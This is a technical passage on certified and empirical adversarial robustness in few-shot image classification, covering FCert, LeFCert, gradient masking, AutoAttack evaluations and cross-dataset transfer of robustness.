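Detection can fail against an attack nobody anticipated. FCert, the method of Wang, Zou and Jia, instead guarantees that a prediction will stay the same under any attack on up to T support images. The attacker may replace those images with anything and change their labels, as long as each class still has K images. T limits the total number of altered images in a *group attack*, and the number altered in each class in an *individual attack*.

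ProtoNet can't offer such a guarantee, because one sufficiently extreme feature vector can drag an average anywhere. FCert discards extreme values first:

1. For each class, compute the distance from the query to each of the K support images, and sort the distances so that $d_1 \le d_2 \le \dots \le d_K$.
2. Drop the $K'$ smallest and the $K'$ largest, and average the rest. The result is the class's *robust distance*.
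3. Predict the class with the smallest robust distance.

$K'$ defaults to its maximum value, (K − 1)/2 rounded down. With five shots, $K'$ is 2 and the robust distance is the median.

The guarantee comes from working out the worst an attacker could do. To make a class look as far away as possible, the best strategy is to take its T nearest images and replace them with images farther away than all the others. Every remaining distance then moves T places down the sorted list. To make a class look close, the attacker does the opposite. For T up to $K'$, the highest and lowest robust distances the attacker can produce are therefore

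$$\overline{R}(T) = \frac{1}{K-2K'}\sum_{i=K'+1+T}^{K-K'+T} d_i, \qquad \underline{R}(T) = \frac{1}{K-2K'}\sum_{i=K'+1-T}^{K-K'-T} d_i$$

If the highest value for the predicted class is still below the lowest value for every other class, no attack of that size can change the prediction.

For example, suppose a listing photograph is at distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 from the reference photographs of parrot A, and 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9 from those of parrot B. The medians are 3 and 7, so FCert predicts A. If the dealer can alter one image of each species, A's median can rise to 4 and B's can fall to 6, so the prediction is safe. With two altered images of each, A's median can rise to 5 and B's can fall to 4, so the guarantee fails. But if the dealer can alter only two images in total, the worst possible pairs of medians are 5 and 7, 4 and 6, or 3 and 4, and A is still closer in each case.

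Wang and colleagues prove that the largest T that passes this test can't be improved, because some attack that alters T + 1 images changes the prediction or at least produces a tie. The owner doesn't need a clean support set to run the test. If at most T of the owner's images differ from the originals and the test passes for T, the originals would have given the same prediction.

The number of shots strictly limits how many altered images FCert can tolerate. With one or two images per class, $K'$ is 0 and FCert guarantees nothing. With three, it can tolerate one altered image. This limit is not a flaw in FCert, because if a class has only one image and the attacker may replace it with anything, the support set contains no information about that class that the owner can trust.

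Wang and colleagues tested FCert on CUB, CIFAR-FS and tieredImageNet, using CLIP and DINOv2 (a large image model from Meta) as frozen backbones. Without an attack, FCert was about as accurate as ProtoNet. They also measured its *certified accuracy*, the share of queries that it classifies correctly with a guarantee that altering T support images won't change the result. This was higher than the accuracy of ProtoNet and a linear head under one actual attack, even though certified accuracy covers every possible attack on T images. The attack they used gives support images of a wrong class nearly the same features as the query.

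FCert also outperformed older certified defences, in which many classifiers or neighbouring images vote on the answer. Voting does not account for how close each support image is to the query, though good pretrained features make that distance informative. FCert is also fast. With CLIP, it takes 0.36 milliseconds per query, compared with 0.34 for ProtoNet and 13.92 for bagging, a voting method that used 1,000 classifiers. However, each result comes from only 20 tasks with one query per class. In 5-way tasks that is 100 query images, so the standard error can reach five percentage points.

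### Adding the class names

Class names are the one source of information in a CLIP classifier that poisoned images can't affect. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* combines them with FCert's approach in LeFCert, which compares the query with the text feature of each class name and with the support images. It gives the text more weight when the support images agree with it. Like FCert, it trims the extreme distances and computes the highest and lowest scores an attacker could produce.

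Two variants assume a more limited attacker. LeFCert-LD assumes the attacker can alter images only up to a certain Euclidean distance, rather than replace them arbitrarily. It uses randomized smoothing to bound how far such an alteration can move an image's features, and a diffusion model to remove the noise that smoothing adds.

LeFCert-C calculates how many predictions, across many queries, an attacker can change with a single budget of altered images. An ordinary certificate treats each query separately, as if the attacker could choose a new set of altered images for each one. In practice, all the queries share one support set, and the alterations that would change one prediction may not change another.

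| Test | Attacker | LeFCert | FCert |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS, 5-way 10-shot | None | 98% | 88% |
| tieredImageNet | Replaces 3 images | 92% | 70% |
| tieredImageNet | Makes small changes to 7 images | 48% (LD) | 0% |
| CIFAR-FS | Alters 4 images, many queries at once | 94% (C) | 37% |

In the last two comparisons, FCert's 0% and 37% are certified against a stronger attacker, who can replace whole images or choose new ones for every query, so part of LeFCert's lead comes from its weaker guarantees. The lead at three replaced images is easier to interpret, but most of it probably comes from the text.

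CLIP given only the class names would be a more demanding baseline. It has no support set, so attacks on support images cannot change its answers, and its certified accuracy equals its clean accuracy for every T. LeFCert is worth using where its certified accuracy is higher than that. On everyday objects, class names alone may already give high accuracy. Photographs should help more in telling apart five similar species of parrot, which would also make a guarantee for them more valuable.

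Neither method protects against altered queries. Wang and colleagues leave combining their method with certificates for query changes to future work. An inspector who used FCert with an ordinary CLIP encoder would have a guarantee about the reference photographs but almost no protection against an altered listing.

### When a clean support set is realistic

Defenders of the query-only assumption can reply that a support set is small enough to protect by hand. Wang and colleagues concede that an attacker may have no access to a small support set from a trusted source. The reply is strongest for 1-shot tasks, where neither FCert nor Tan and colleagues' detector can help but the owner needs only five trustworthy photographs. In the largest setting in the FCert tests, with 15 images of each of 15 classes, the owner must trace 225 images, and trimming works much better than in 1-shot tasks.

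Many real support sets will mix trusted and untrusted images, and an owner who knows where the images came from can use that to set the T that a certificate needs. If three of the photographs of each species come from the museum and two from the web, at most two per species can be altered. FCert can tolerate two in a 5-shot task, provided that the gap in distance between the predicted species and the others is large enough.

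It is less clear whether a defence trained on attacked queries also helps when the support images are altered, though there is some reason to expect that it does. An image that is a query in one episode may be a support image in the next, so training that makes query features less sensitive should do the same for support features. If no permitted change can move an image's features by more than some distance r, then altering every support image in a ProtoNet task moves the midpoint between two prototypes by at most r. Altering one of five support images in a single class moves it by at most r/10.

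Goldblum and colleagues' experiments with MAML offer indirect evidence. To try to make MAML more robust, they attacked the support images during adaptation. Like Xu, Li and colleagues' attack, theirs raises the loss on the support set itself. In 5-shot miniImageNet tasks, undefended MAML lost almost half of its accuracy on clean queries when it adapted to such images, but MAML trained on attacked queries lost almost none. However, the latter model was right only a third of the time to begin with, so it had less accuracy to lose, and unlike ASP's alterations, these were not designed to cause errors on queries.

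Goldblum and colleagues trained a version of MAML on attacked support images as well as attacked queries. Even when it then adapted to attacked support images, it did no better than the version trained on attacked queries alone, scoring 30.44% on clean queries and 23.03% on attacked ones. The extra attacks may have been the wrong ones. Oldewage and colleagues propose a form of adversarial training that, they report, significantly improves robustness to attacks on both the support set and the queries.

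Training against ASP itself would take a lot of computation, because every step of the attack has to run through the learner's adaptation, and training would still have to include the usual attack on the queries. It would also cover only small changes to the pixels, and a backbone that is robust to those gives no protection against an attacker who can swap in a different photograph.

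## Whether the published results can be compared

Much of the dispute over episodes depends on gaps of a few percentage points, often between figures from different papers. Three papers report nearly the same results for adversarial querying but very different results for plain robust transfer, the simplest method, even though all three test 5-shot miniImageNet tasks with 20-step PGD at 8/255. The table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy.

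| Paper | Backbone | Adversarial querying | Robust transfer | Head for transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldblum and colleagues | R2-D2's own | 57.87% / 31.52% | 39.13% / 25.33% | Ridge regression |
| Subramanya and Pirsiavash | ResNet18 | 59.32% / 32.18% | 59.30% / 27.96% | Linear |
| Subramanya and Pirsiavash | ResNet12 | 69.69% / 35.55% | 65.83% / 35.29% | Linear, averaged weights |
| Dong and colleagues, 2022 | ResNet-12 | 64.47% / 30.80% | 60.65% / 47.41% | Prototypes |

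Depending on the row, robust transfer is six points less robust than adversarial querying, about equal to it, or almost 17 points more robust.

Even the agreement on adversarial querying is partly coincidence. The three figures near 31% come from three different backbones, and the two papers that both used ResNet-12 report 35.55% and 30.80% on it. On 5-shot CIFAR-FS, Goldblum and colleagues report 44.80% and Dong and colleagues 44.01%, but Subramanya and Pirsiavash got 34.24% with ResNet18.

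### Backbone, head and training schedule

The backbone explains some of the spread. With a linear head and averaged weights, Subramanya and Pirsiavash measured 30.63% on ResNet18 and 35.29% on ResNet12. Their ResNet12 result is still 12 points below the 47.41% from a network with nominally the same architecture.

A bad head can ruin robustness, as distribution calibration did, but reasonable heads differ much less. When Goldblum and colleagues transferred a backbone to ProtoNet's head, robust accuracy was 22.31%, lower than with ridge regression. Li and colleagues put three different heads on adversarially trained networks, and accuracy under their FGSM attack was between 36.58% and 38.19%. These results don't suggest that using prototypes alone adds 12 points.

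In 2024, Dong and colleagues reran Subramanya and Pirsiavash's method on ResNet-12 and measured 61.65% clean accuracy and 47.85% robust accuracy under PGD. Subramanya and Pirsiavash's own best ResNet-12 result was 66.48% clean and 38.83% robust. The method is nominally the same, so the gap of at least nine points in robust accuracy must come from how the two groups built, trained or attacked the network. Adversarial querying had lower robust accuracy in the rerun, and ordinary training's lead over it grew from 3 points to 17.

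The training schedule is a plausible cause. Subramanya and Pirsiavash trained for 250 epochs with very little weight decay on the backbone, while Dong and colleagues trained for 100 epochs and cut the learning rate tenfold after epochs 60 and 80. Long adversarial training often leads to *robust overfitting*, in which accuracy on attacked test images peaks and then falls while clean accuracy keeps rising. Higher clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy after 250 epochs would fit that pattern. But none of these papers compares the two schedules on the same network, so this is a conjecture.

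Training settings can matter this much. Goldblum and colleagues tried a version of adversarial querying with the TRADES loss, which adds a penalty when the predictions for clean and attacked images disagree. Doubling the penalty's weight from 3 to 6 lowered robust accuracy on 5-shot miniImageNet from 32.30% to 22.04%. On CIFAR-FS, the same change lowered it by less than a percentage point.

### Attacking the adapted head

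The other possible reason the results differ is the attack. A white-box attack on a few-shot classifier has to maximise the loss of the head that labels the query, which is the one fitted to the support set. An evaluation of robust transfer that computes the attack through the discarded base-class head, or from the features alone, can miss perturbations that would make the classifier mislabel the query.

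In the earlier two-dimensional example, the prototypes were at (0, 0) and (2, 0), and the query was at (0.8, 0), 0.2 from the boundary. Suppose the attacker can shift the query's features by 0.25 in any direction. An attack through the adapted head moves the query right to (1.05, 0) and succeeds. If the base-class head separates its classes along the second feature, an attack through it moves the query to (0.8, 0.25), where the probability of the right class is still 69%. An attack at 45° to the direction of the boundary reaches about 0.98 on the first feature, just short of the boundary at 1, and also fails. The classifier is equally vulnerable in all three cases, but it would be recorded as robust under the two failed attacks.

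Goldblum and colleagues define their attack through the adapted classifier. Dong and colleagues state that their attack passes through the backbone and the feature purifier and that they then classify with prototypes, but they do not state whether the attack's loss comes from those prototypes. In their 2024 paper, they describe their attacks as adaptive and repeat the 2022 PGD figures for GR. This makes it less likely that the loss came from something other than the prototypes, but does not rule it out.

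A smaller difference is when the attack stops. Goldblum and colleagues' version of PGD ends as soon as the model misclassifies the image. An attack that always runs 20 steps and checks only the last image will miss some successes, because an image can be misclassified at step seven but classified correctly again by step 20.

### Gradient masking

An attack that goes through the right head can also fail because of *gradient masking*, which means that the classifier's gradients give an attacker little useful information even though small changes to the image would fool it. The network may contain a rounding step, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, or a random step that changes the gradient each time. Overconfidence alone can also cause gradient masking.

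Multiplying every feature in the two-dimensional example by 20 leaves the classifier exactly as vulnerable as before, but raises its measured robust accuracy. The squared distances to the two prototypes now differ by 320, and the probability of the wrong class is about 10⁻¹³⁹. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, both that probability and the gradient round to zero. FGSM and PGD follow the sign of the gradient, so they leave the image where it is.

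The remedy is an *adaptive attack*, which the evaluator designs for the particular defence. In a 2019 checklist, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises, Carlini and colleagues recommend adaptive attacks, a varied set of attacks, and a check that each attack has converged. If the defence is random, the attacker averages gradients over many draws, as in the test of closed-loop prompting. If a step has no useful gradient, the attacker runs the real step in the forward pass but uses a smooth approximation to compute the gradient.

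The choice of attack can make a large difference to the results. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) defends a system that learns to spot faulty objects from a few images. On one dataset of industrial objects, its score for telling faulty images from normal ones (where 50% is guessing) was 97.7% on clean images and 76.2% under 20-step PGD at 8/255. An adaptive attack that combined both techniques lowered it to 67.1%. On another dataset, the adaptive attack was slightly weaker than PGD, so both are worth running.

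Some simple checks also help. More attack steps or restarts should not change the result much, and an attacker without access to the gradients should do worse than one with access. A large enough budget should defeat any defence, since at about 128/255 an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. Subramanya and Pirsiavash raised the number of steps and the budget, with reassuring results. Goldblum and colleagues attacked their R2-D2 models on 5-shot CIFAR-FS with images computed against a different network. Accuracy was 59.68% for adversarial querying and 42.02% for robust transfer, well above the white-box figures of 44.80% and 33.33%, as expected.

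On miniImageNet, running PGD with restarts lowered the transferred model's robust accuracy by 5.6 points but that of adversarial querying by only 1.2, so a single run had evidently overestimated the transferred model's robustness.

### AutoAttack and the warning signs

AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that the evaluator does not need to tune. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), it is the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for conventional robust classifiers. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses the ordinary loss, and the other aims at particular wrong classes with a loss built from ratios of score differences. Multiplying all the scores by 400, as in the example above, leaves these ratios unchanged, so overconfidence does not hide the direction to the boundary. The third attack, FAB, looks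 for the smallest change that alters the prediction. The fourth, Square, changes random square patches and keeps whatever raises the loss. It uses no gradients, so masking them does not stop it.

AutoAttack needs a classifier that outputs a score for each class. A few-shot learner with fixed prototypes can use negative distances to the prototypes as scores, but the evaluator must first attach the adapted head. AutoAttack does not adjust automatically to an unusual defence.

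It also has critics. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that it reduces nearly all models without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy, which makes them hard to rank. The paper also cites complaints that the altered images are easy to detect and that the results depend on image resolution. The complaint about resolution matters when comparing results on 32 × 32 CIFAR-FS images with results on 84 × 84 miniImageNet images.

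Dong and colleagues' 2024 paper contains the main AutoAttack comparison for standard few-shot tasks. The table combines that paper's PGD and AutoAttack results for ResNet-12 with the FGSM results from their 2022 paper, all on 5-shot miniImageNet with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Method | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | Fall from PGD to AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial querying | 32.16% | 30.80% | 25.72% | 5.1 points |
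| R-MAML | 44.75% | 45.78% | 36.12% | 9.7 points |
| Li and colleagues | – | 50.83% | 46.50% | 4.3 points |
| Subramanya and Pirsiavash | – | 47.85% | 45.23% | 2.6 points |
| GR | 53.33% | 50.71% | 47.59% | 3.1 points |
| RESISTANCE | – | 53.84% | 50.52% | 3.3 points |

R-MAML's row shows accuracy a point higher under 20 steps of PGD than under one step of FGSM, a classic warning sign because PGD should be at least as damaging. The 95% confidence intervals are only about 0.4 points either way, so the choice of test tasks probably doesn't explain the difference. Accuracy then falls by almost ten points under AutoAttack, far more than for any other method. PGD clearly overstated R-MAML's robustness, whether because gradients were masked or because the attack was poorly configured. With a four-layer network on 1-shot CIFAR-FS, R-MAML fell even further, from 27.61% to 15.39%, which is worse than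 guessing.

R-MAML's reported robust accuracy is also oddly higher under a larger attack. The original R-MAML paper reported 22.9% for a basic version on 1-shot miniImageNet, at a budget of 2/255. Dong and colleagues report 25.69% for R-MAML with a four-layer network at 8/255. Training against larger perturbations could account for some of the difference, and their clean accuracy was lower (33.98% against 40.9%), but one would still expect the larger attack to reduce robust accuracy.

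For the other methods, AutoAttack changes the scores but barely changes the ranking. Ordinary adversarial training still beats adversarial querying by about 20 points in these tests, and the only methods to swap places are GR and Li and colleagues' method, which score nearly the same. If the high transfer results came from a weak PGD attack, AutoAttack should have revealed it, so differences in training now look like the better explanation.

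That inference depends on one group's software. The 2024 paper repeats the 2022 PGD figures for adversarial querying, R-MAML and GR, so it is not an independent replication. If the attack bypassed the adapted head, the AutoAttack figures would be misleading too. At least one pair of figures is inconsistent. On 5-shot FC100 with a four-layer network, R-MAML scores 17.67% under PGD and 18.75% under AutoAttack, but AutoAttack contains stronger versions of PGD, so its figure should be lower. Both figures are below chance, so no conclusion about defences depends on them.

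Under AutoAttack, too, GR loses accuracy unusually slowly as the budget grows, from 52.63% at 4/255 to 40.92% at 12/255. GR may simply be very robust beyond the budget it trained on. Dong and colleagues stopped at 16/255, and testing at far larger budgets would help settle this.

As of late 2026, no other group appears to have published an AutoAttack comparison of these methods on standard few-shot tasks. AutoAttack is more common in work on CLIP, but with smaller perturbation budgets. Zhou and colleagues used it to test FAP at budgets of up to 4/255. *Evolution-based Region Adversarial Prompt Learning for Robustness Enhancement in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tuned prompts on 16 images per class and beat FAP under AutoAttack on 10 of 11 datasets, by 3.29 points on average.

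### Li and colleagues' results under stronger attacks

Li and colleagues' main tests are much easier than the others because they use FGSM with a budget of at most 0.01, or about 2.6/255. Their defences also train on FGSM, which is a single-step attack. Networks trained on single-step attacks sometimes learn to defeat only those attacks, a failure called *catastrophic overfitting*. *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization* (2024) reports AutoAttack results for conventional classifiers to rule out such false robustness.

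The difference is large for DN4. The FGSM-trained model that scored only 28.60% under ten-step PGD had kept 58.51% under FGSM at 0.01. Li and colleagues also tested their PGD-trained models, whose training budget was 0.02 (about 5.1/255), against four attacks:

| PGD-trained DN4, 5-shot miniImageNet | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 59.86% | 50.31% | 48.99% | 29.63% |
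| KLD | 64.58% | 58.03% | 50.67% | 31.90% |
| TCD | 64.47% | 58.83% | 50.55% | 32.39% |
| SKL | 64.48% | 58.04% | 42.21% | 22.77% |

DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner look for the smallest change that fools the classifier and have no fixed ε, so their columns can't be compared with the first two, but methods can still be compared within each column. SKL, the penalty that looked best in the FGSM tests, gains almost eight points under PGD but loses about seven under DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. KLD and TCD help against all four attacks. Perhaps SKL makes the gradients of the ordinary loss less useful to an attacker without moving the decision boundary much further away. However, SKL did best of the four methods under Carlini–Wagner in 1-shot tasks, so an unlucky training run may also have contributed to the 5-shot result.

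### Variation between training runs

Unusually, Li and colleagues examined how chance affects results. They list five sources of variation: hardware, software release, code, the random starting weights and data order, and graphics-card libraries, which can give slightly different results each time they run. They plotted the results of six runs per model but did not give the exact spread.

The published tables offer a rough idea of its size. Li and colleagues' FGSM-trained DN4 scores 54.97% in one table and 58.51% in another, under the same nominal attack. Goldblum and colleagues report 44.80% for R2-D2 with adversarial querying on CIFAR-FS under PGD from one starting point, and 46.57% with 20 restarts. Extra restarts can only lower the accuracy of a given network on given images, and the sampling error is about 0.13 points, so the second figure probably comes from another training run. (The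 same tables give an identical DeepFool result, 14.45%, on both CIFAR-FS and miniImageNet, which looks like a copying error.)

If runs vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1. A new method that is no better than the old one would then lead by two points or more about one time in six. The 1.5 is only a guess, but with variation of that size, Subramanya and Pirsiavash's lead of 1.2 points with ResNet18 is weak evidence by itself. Their calibrated centroid leads on all six backbones, which would have a 1 in 64 chance of happening if the methods were equally good and the six results were independent. Consistency across backbones is therefore better evidence than the size of any one lead, although a mistake in shared code would affect all six.

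### Combining clean and robust accuracy in one score

Even two reliable pairs of figures can be hard to rank when one method is better on clean images and the other under attack. Li and colleagues propose combining clean accuracy $C$ and robust accuracy $R$ in an F-score, borrowed from information retrieval:

$$F_{\beta} = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{C\,R}{\beta^2 C + R}$$

With β = 1, both accuracies count equally. A smaller β favours clean accuracy and a larger one robust accuracy.

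A score that combines clean and robust accuracy still requires a decision about how much each matters, because the weight β can change which method ranks higher. In Subramanya and Pirsiavash's ResNet12 results, adversarial querying has 69.69% clean and 35.55% robust accuracy, and the calibrated centroid has 66.48% and 38.83%. With β = 1, the score is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, so adversarial querying scores 2 × 69.69 × 35.55 / (69.69 + 35.55) = 47.1, and the calibrated centroid scores 49.0. With β = 0.5, which gives clean accuracy more weight, adversarial querying scores 58.5 and the calibrated centroid scores 58.2.

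The wildlife inspector would do better to estimate the share $p$ of listing photographs that dealers have altered. The expected accuracy is then $(1-p)C + pR$, where $C$ is the accuracy on unaltered photographs and $R$ is the accuracy on altered ones. The two methods have the same expected accuracy when $p$ is about 49%, so adversarial querying is the better choice if most photographs are unaltered. The F-score is instead a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of $C$ and $R$.

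The F₁ score also does not show how the evaluator measured $R$, so a score based on FGSM at 2.6/255 looks the same as one based on AutoAttack at 8/255. It does not account for guessing either. In a 5-way task, a classifier that gives every image the same label has 20% clean and 20% robust accuracy, and so an F₁ of 20. This is higher than the 15.4 for undefended DN4, which has 70.39% clean accuracy and 8.65% under FGSM.

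### Guarantees against altered queries

An attack gives only an upper limit on a classifier's true robust accuracy, since a better attack may exist, while a certificate gives a lower limit. *Interval bound propagation*, which Subramanya and Pirsiavash combined with their few-shot heads, bounds the values layer by layer, up to the class scores. If the lowest possible score of the right class is still above the highest possible score of every other class, the classifier will be correct under every permitted change to the image.

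The ranges are usually too wide, because the method treats features as if they varied independently. Suppose two features are both the sum of the same two pixel values, and each pixel value may change by 0.03. Each feature can then change by 0.06. If the next layer subtracts one feature from the other, the result is always zero, but the method gives it a range of -0.12 to 0.12. This extra width accumulates over many layers, so networks need special training to keep the ranges narrow.

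In the 1-shot CIFAR-FS test, the calibrated centroid's accuracy against the best possible attack on the test images must lie between its verified accuracy of 23.25% and its 28.12% accuracy under PGD, a range of less than five points. PGD and AutoAttack alone provide only an upper bound. With ordinary adversarial training for 250 epochs instead of 1,000, the same backbone and head had a similar accuracy of 27.16% under PGD.

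Randomized smoothing averages the features of many noisy copies of the query instead of tracking ranges through the layers. Pautov and colleagues adapted it to few-shot learners as smoothed embeddings. If the noise has standard deviation σ and no feature vector is longer than 1, a change of Euclidean length $r$ in the image can move the average by at most about $0.8\,r/\sigma$. The prediction is safe as long as this bound is less than the average's distance to the decision boundary.

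If a query's averaged features are 0.2 from the boundary and σ = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the guarantee covers changes of length up to about 0.06. The usual attack at 8/255 can change a miniImageNet picture by more than 70 times that length. Spread evenly over the picture, the guaranteed length is about 0.1/255 per value. More noise would extend the guarantee but make the parrots harder to tell apart.

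## Whether robustness learned on some classes carries over to others

In miniImageNet and CIFAR-FS, the novel classes often resemble the base classes. The difference may be larger for a wildlife inspector who uses a network trained on dogs, lorries and teapots to classify photographs of parrots. Supporters of episodic training and supporters of ordinary adversarial training make opposite predictions about how well robustness will carry over as that difference grows.

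Li and colleagues expect robustness to carry over to new classes better with episodic training than with non-episodic training, because episodic training requires similar tasks but not similar images. Its advantage should therefore hold or grow as the new classes become less like the base classes. Dong and colleagues expect the opposite, because they think episodic training overfits the base classes. Both groups trained networks on one dataset and tested them on another, and each found that its preferred kind of training did better.

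### Between miniImageNet and CIFAR-FS

In 2022, Dong and colleagues trained networks on miniImageNet and tested them on CIFAR-FS, then did the reverse. The table compares these results with those of ResNet-12 networks trained and tested on the same dataset. GR, their own method, adds three components to ordinary adversarial training. All figures are for 5-shot tasks and show clean accuracy first, then accuracy under PGD at 8/255.

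| Method | CIFAR-FS, trained on CIFAR-FS | CIFAR-FS, trained on miniImageNet | miniImageNet, trained on miniImageNet | miniImageNet, trained on CIFAR-FS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial querying | 65.78% / 44.01% | 61.05% / 37.33% | 64.47% / 30.80% | 52.91% / 18.81% |
| R-MAML | 65.61% / 34.77% | 45.34% / 14.99% | 62.75% / 45.78% | 36.60% / 25.83% |
| GR without its auxiliary classifier | – | 61.53% / 46.85% | – | 52.56% / 35.11% |
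| GR | 66.99% / 52.66% | 61.76% / 52.72% | 64.60% / 50.71% | 53.72% / 40.40% |

GR's lead in robust accuracy is larger when the training and test datasets differ, as expected if the overfitting explanation is correct. Its lead over adversarial querying grows from 8.7 to 15.4 points on CIFAR-FS and from 19.9 to 21.6 on miniImageNet. Its lead over R-MAML at least doubles on both datasets.

R-MAML's losses are weak evidence for that explanation, though. Its clean accuracy falls by 20 points in one direction and 26 in the other, so it is worse at recognising the new classes even without an attack. Adversarial querying is a better test because its clean accuracy stays within about a point of GR's in every column.

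Much of GR's advantage after transfer comes from its auxiliary classifier, which learns to distinguish clean features from attacked ones. Without it, GR is close to ordinary adversarial training. When models are trained and tested on miniImageNet, ordinary adversarial training with any one of GR's three components beats adversarial querying, an episodic method, by about 18 points. When they are trained on CIFAR-FS instead, GR without the auxiliary classifier beats adversarial querying by 16.3 points. If episodic training had caused overfitting, the gap on miniImageNet should have widened after transfer, but it did not.

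### Why one transferred network lost no robust accuracy

GR scores 52.72% under attack on CIFAR-FS when trained on miniImageNet, and 52.66% when trained on CIFAR-FS itself. Surprisingly, training on a different dataset did not lower its accuracy under attack.

The transferred network lost 5.2 points of clean accuracy. When Dong and colleagues moved a network between datasets, they left out one of GR's components, the feature purifier, which works only for feature vectors of one size. In their miniImageNet tests, removing one of the three components lowered robust accuracy by 0.6 to 1.5 points, so the missing purifier makes the match more surprising.

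Image size may be part of the explanation. A network trained on miniImageNet learns to resist an attacker who controls 21,168 pixel values, while a CIFAR-FS image has only 3,072. If the network received the small images at their original size, it may have faced an easier attack than in training. A network trained on CIFAR-FS would face a harder attack on miniImageNet, and GR did lose 10.3 points there. But adversarial querying and R-MAML had the same advantage as GR when moving from miniImageNet to CIFAR-FS and still lost 6.7 and 19.8 points, so image size can't be the whole explanation.

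The auxiliary classifier adds 5.9 points of robust accuracy after transfer to CIFAR-FS and 5.3 after transfer to miniImageNet. When training and testing both used miniImageNet, no single component added more than 1.4 points to ordinary adversarial training. Dong and colleagues think the classifier helps the backbone learn features that generalise. It might also change the features so that PGD, the only attack used in these tests, misses successful attacks on unfamiliar images. GR later lost only 3.1 points under AutoAttack on miniImageNet, which is reassuring, but no one seems to have run AutoAttack on the transferred networks. Training on miniImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 × 32 would show how much image size matters.

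### From everyday photographs to dogs, cars and birds

Li and colleagues trained DN4 on miniImageNet and tested it on three datasets of similar-looking classes: dog breeds, car models and bird species. They used 5-shot tasks and FGSM at 0.01, a much weaker attack. The last column shows results for episodic adversarial training on other classes from the test dataset.

| Test dataset | Ordinary adversarial training | Episodic adversarial training | Episodic with the SKL penalty | Episodic, trained on the same dataset |
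|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 37.30% / 22.31% | 55.89% / 38.67% | 55.23% / 44.83% | 74.63% / 49.86% |
| Cars | 38.60% / 24.18% | 48.71% / 34.54% | 49.05% / 40.68% | 89.66% / 56.08% |
| Birds | 46.88% / 33.87% | 65.23% / 44.21% | 65.31% / 57.01% | 87.43% / 66.15% |

Episodic training leads in robust accuracy on all three datasets, by 16.4 points on dogs and just over 10 on cars and birds. Its lead on miniImageNet was 16.8 points, so the advantage doesn't grow as the new classes become less like the training classes. SKL, which penalises differences between the predictions for clean and attacked images, adds between 6 and 13 points after transfer. That gain may not hold under stronger attacks, since SKL did worse than no penalty under two of the four attacks on miniImageNet.

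The two groups' results conflict less than they seem to. Episodic training was already far ahead in Li and colleagues' miniImageNet tests and far behind in Dong and colleagues', and each group's ranking mostly held when the dataset changed. The groups used different learners, networks and attacks, and DN4 benefits from episodic training far more than ProtoNet does. Neither set of tests shows that distance itself favours one kind of training.

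Accuracy can drop sharply when the base classes are very different from the new ones. In the bird results, training on miniImageNet instead of other bird species lowers both clean and robust accuracy by about 22 points, though some of this may come from the extra data augmentation that Li and colleagues used on the bird photographs. Even so, using other birds as base classes would probably help the inspector more than choosing well between episodes and ordinary training.

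### A bound for shared features

Theory can give more precise conditions under which robustness should carry over. In *Adversarially Robust Multi-task Representation Learning*, Watkins, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2024) study a learner with $t$ source tasks, $n$ labelled examples of each, and a target task with only $m$ examples. The tasks share a backbone that turns an image of $d$ values into $k$ features, and each task has its own head.

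Training has two stages. The learner first fits the backbone and all the source heads together, minimising the average loss on attacked source examples. It then freezes the backbone and fits a new head to attacked examples of the target task. With high probability, its loss on attacked target images exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most about

$$\frac{1}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{d\,C(F)}{n}+\frac{d\,C(H)}{nt}}\;+\;\sqrt{\frac{k\,C(F_0)}{m}}\;+\;\rho$$

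Here $C(H)$, $C(F)$ and $C(F_0)$ measure the complexity of the possible backbones, source heads and target heads, while ν and ρ describe how well the source tasks prepare the learner for the target. The formula leaves out constants and logarithms.

The backbone is by far the most complex part of a deep network, and its complexity is divided by $nt$, the total number of source examples. The few target examples are needed only to fit the head. The attack contributes a factor of $d$, the input dimension, to the source terms but only $k$, the feature dimension, to the target term, because the new head takes features as input. With 84 × 84 color images and a ResNet-12 that outputs 640 features, $d$ is about 33 times $k$.

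Each source task needs enough examples of its own, because each one adds another head to fit. For the same reason, adding source tasks does not reduce every source term.

The bound is too loose to guarantee anything for 25 photographs. With $k$ = 640 and $m$ = 25, the square root of $k/m$ is about 5, even before accounting for the complexity of the head, while a loss on a scale from 0 to 1 can never be more than 1 too high. The bound does give a rate, with the target term halving when the number of reference photographs quadruples. For smooth losses, Watkins and colleagues prove a faster rate, in which quadrupling the photographs cuts the term to a quarter, but only if some backbone and heads achieve zero loss under attack. Few-shot learners do not seem close to that case, since robust accuracy on 5-shot miniImageNet is only slightly above 50%.

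The theorem supports neither side of the dispute over episodes. Its source tasks resemble episodes because they have separate heads on a shared backbone, but a 64-class classifier can also be viewed as 64 tasks, each of which separates one class from the rest.

### What happens when the source tasks are not diverse enough

The numbers ν and ρ come from a condition called *robust task diversity*. Let $E_{src}(h)$ be the excess loss under attack that remains on the source tasks when backbone $h$ has the best possible heads, and let $E_{tar}(h)$ be the same for the target task. The source tasks are diverse enough if every possible backbone satisfies

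$$E_{tar}(h) \le \frac{1}{\nu}\,E_{src}(h) + \rho$$

A backbone that is nearly perfect for the source tasks must then be nearly perfect for the target too. If ν is 0.1 and ρ is 0, an excess of 0.02 on the source tasks means the excess on the target is at most 0.2.

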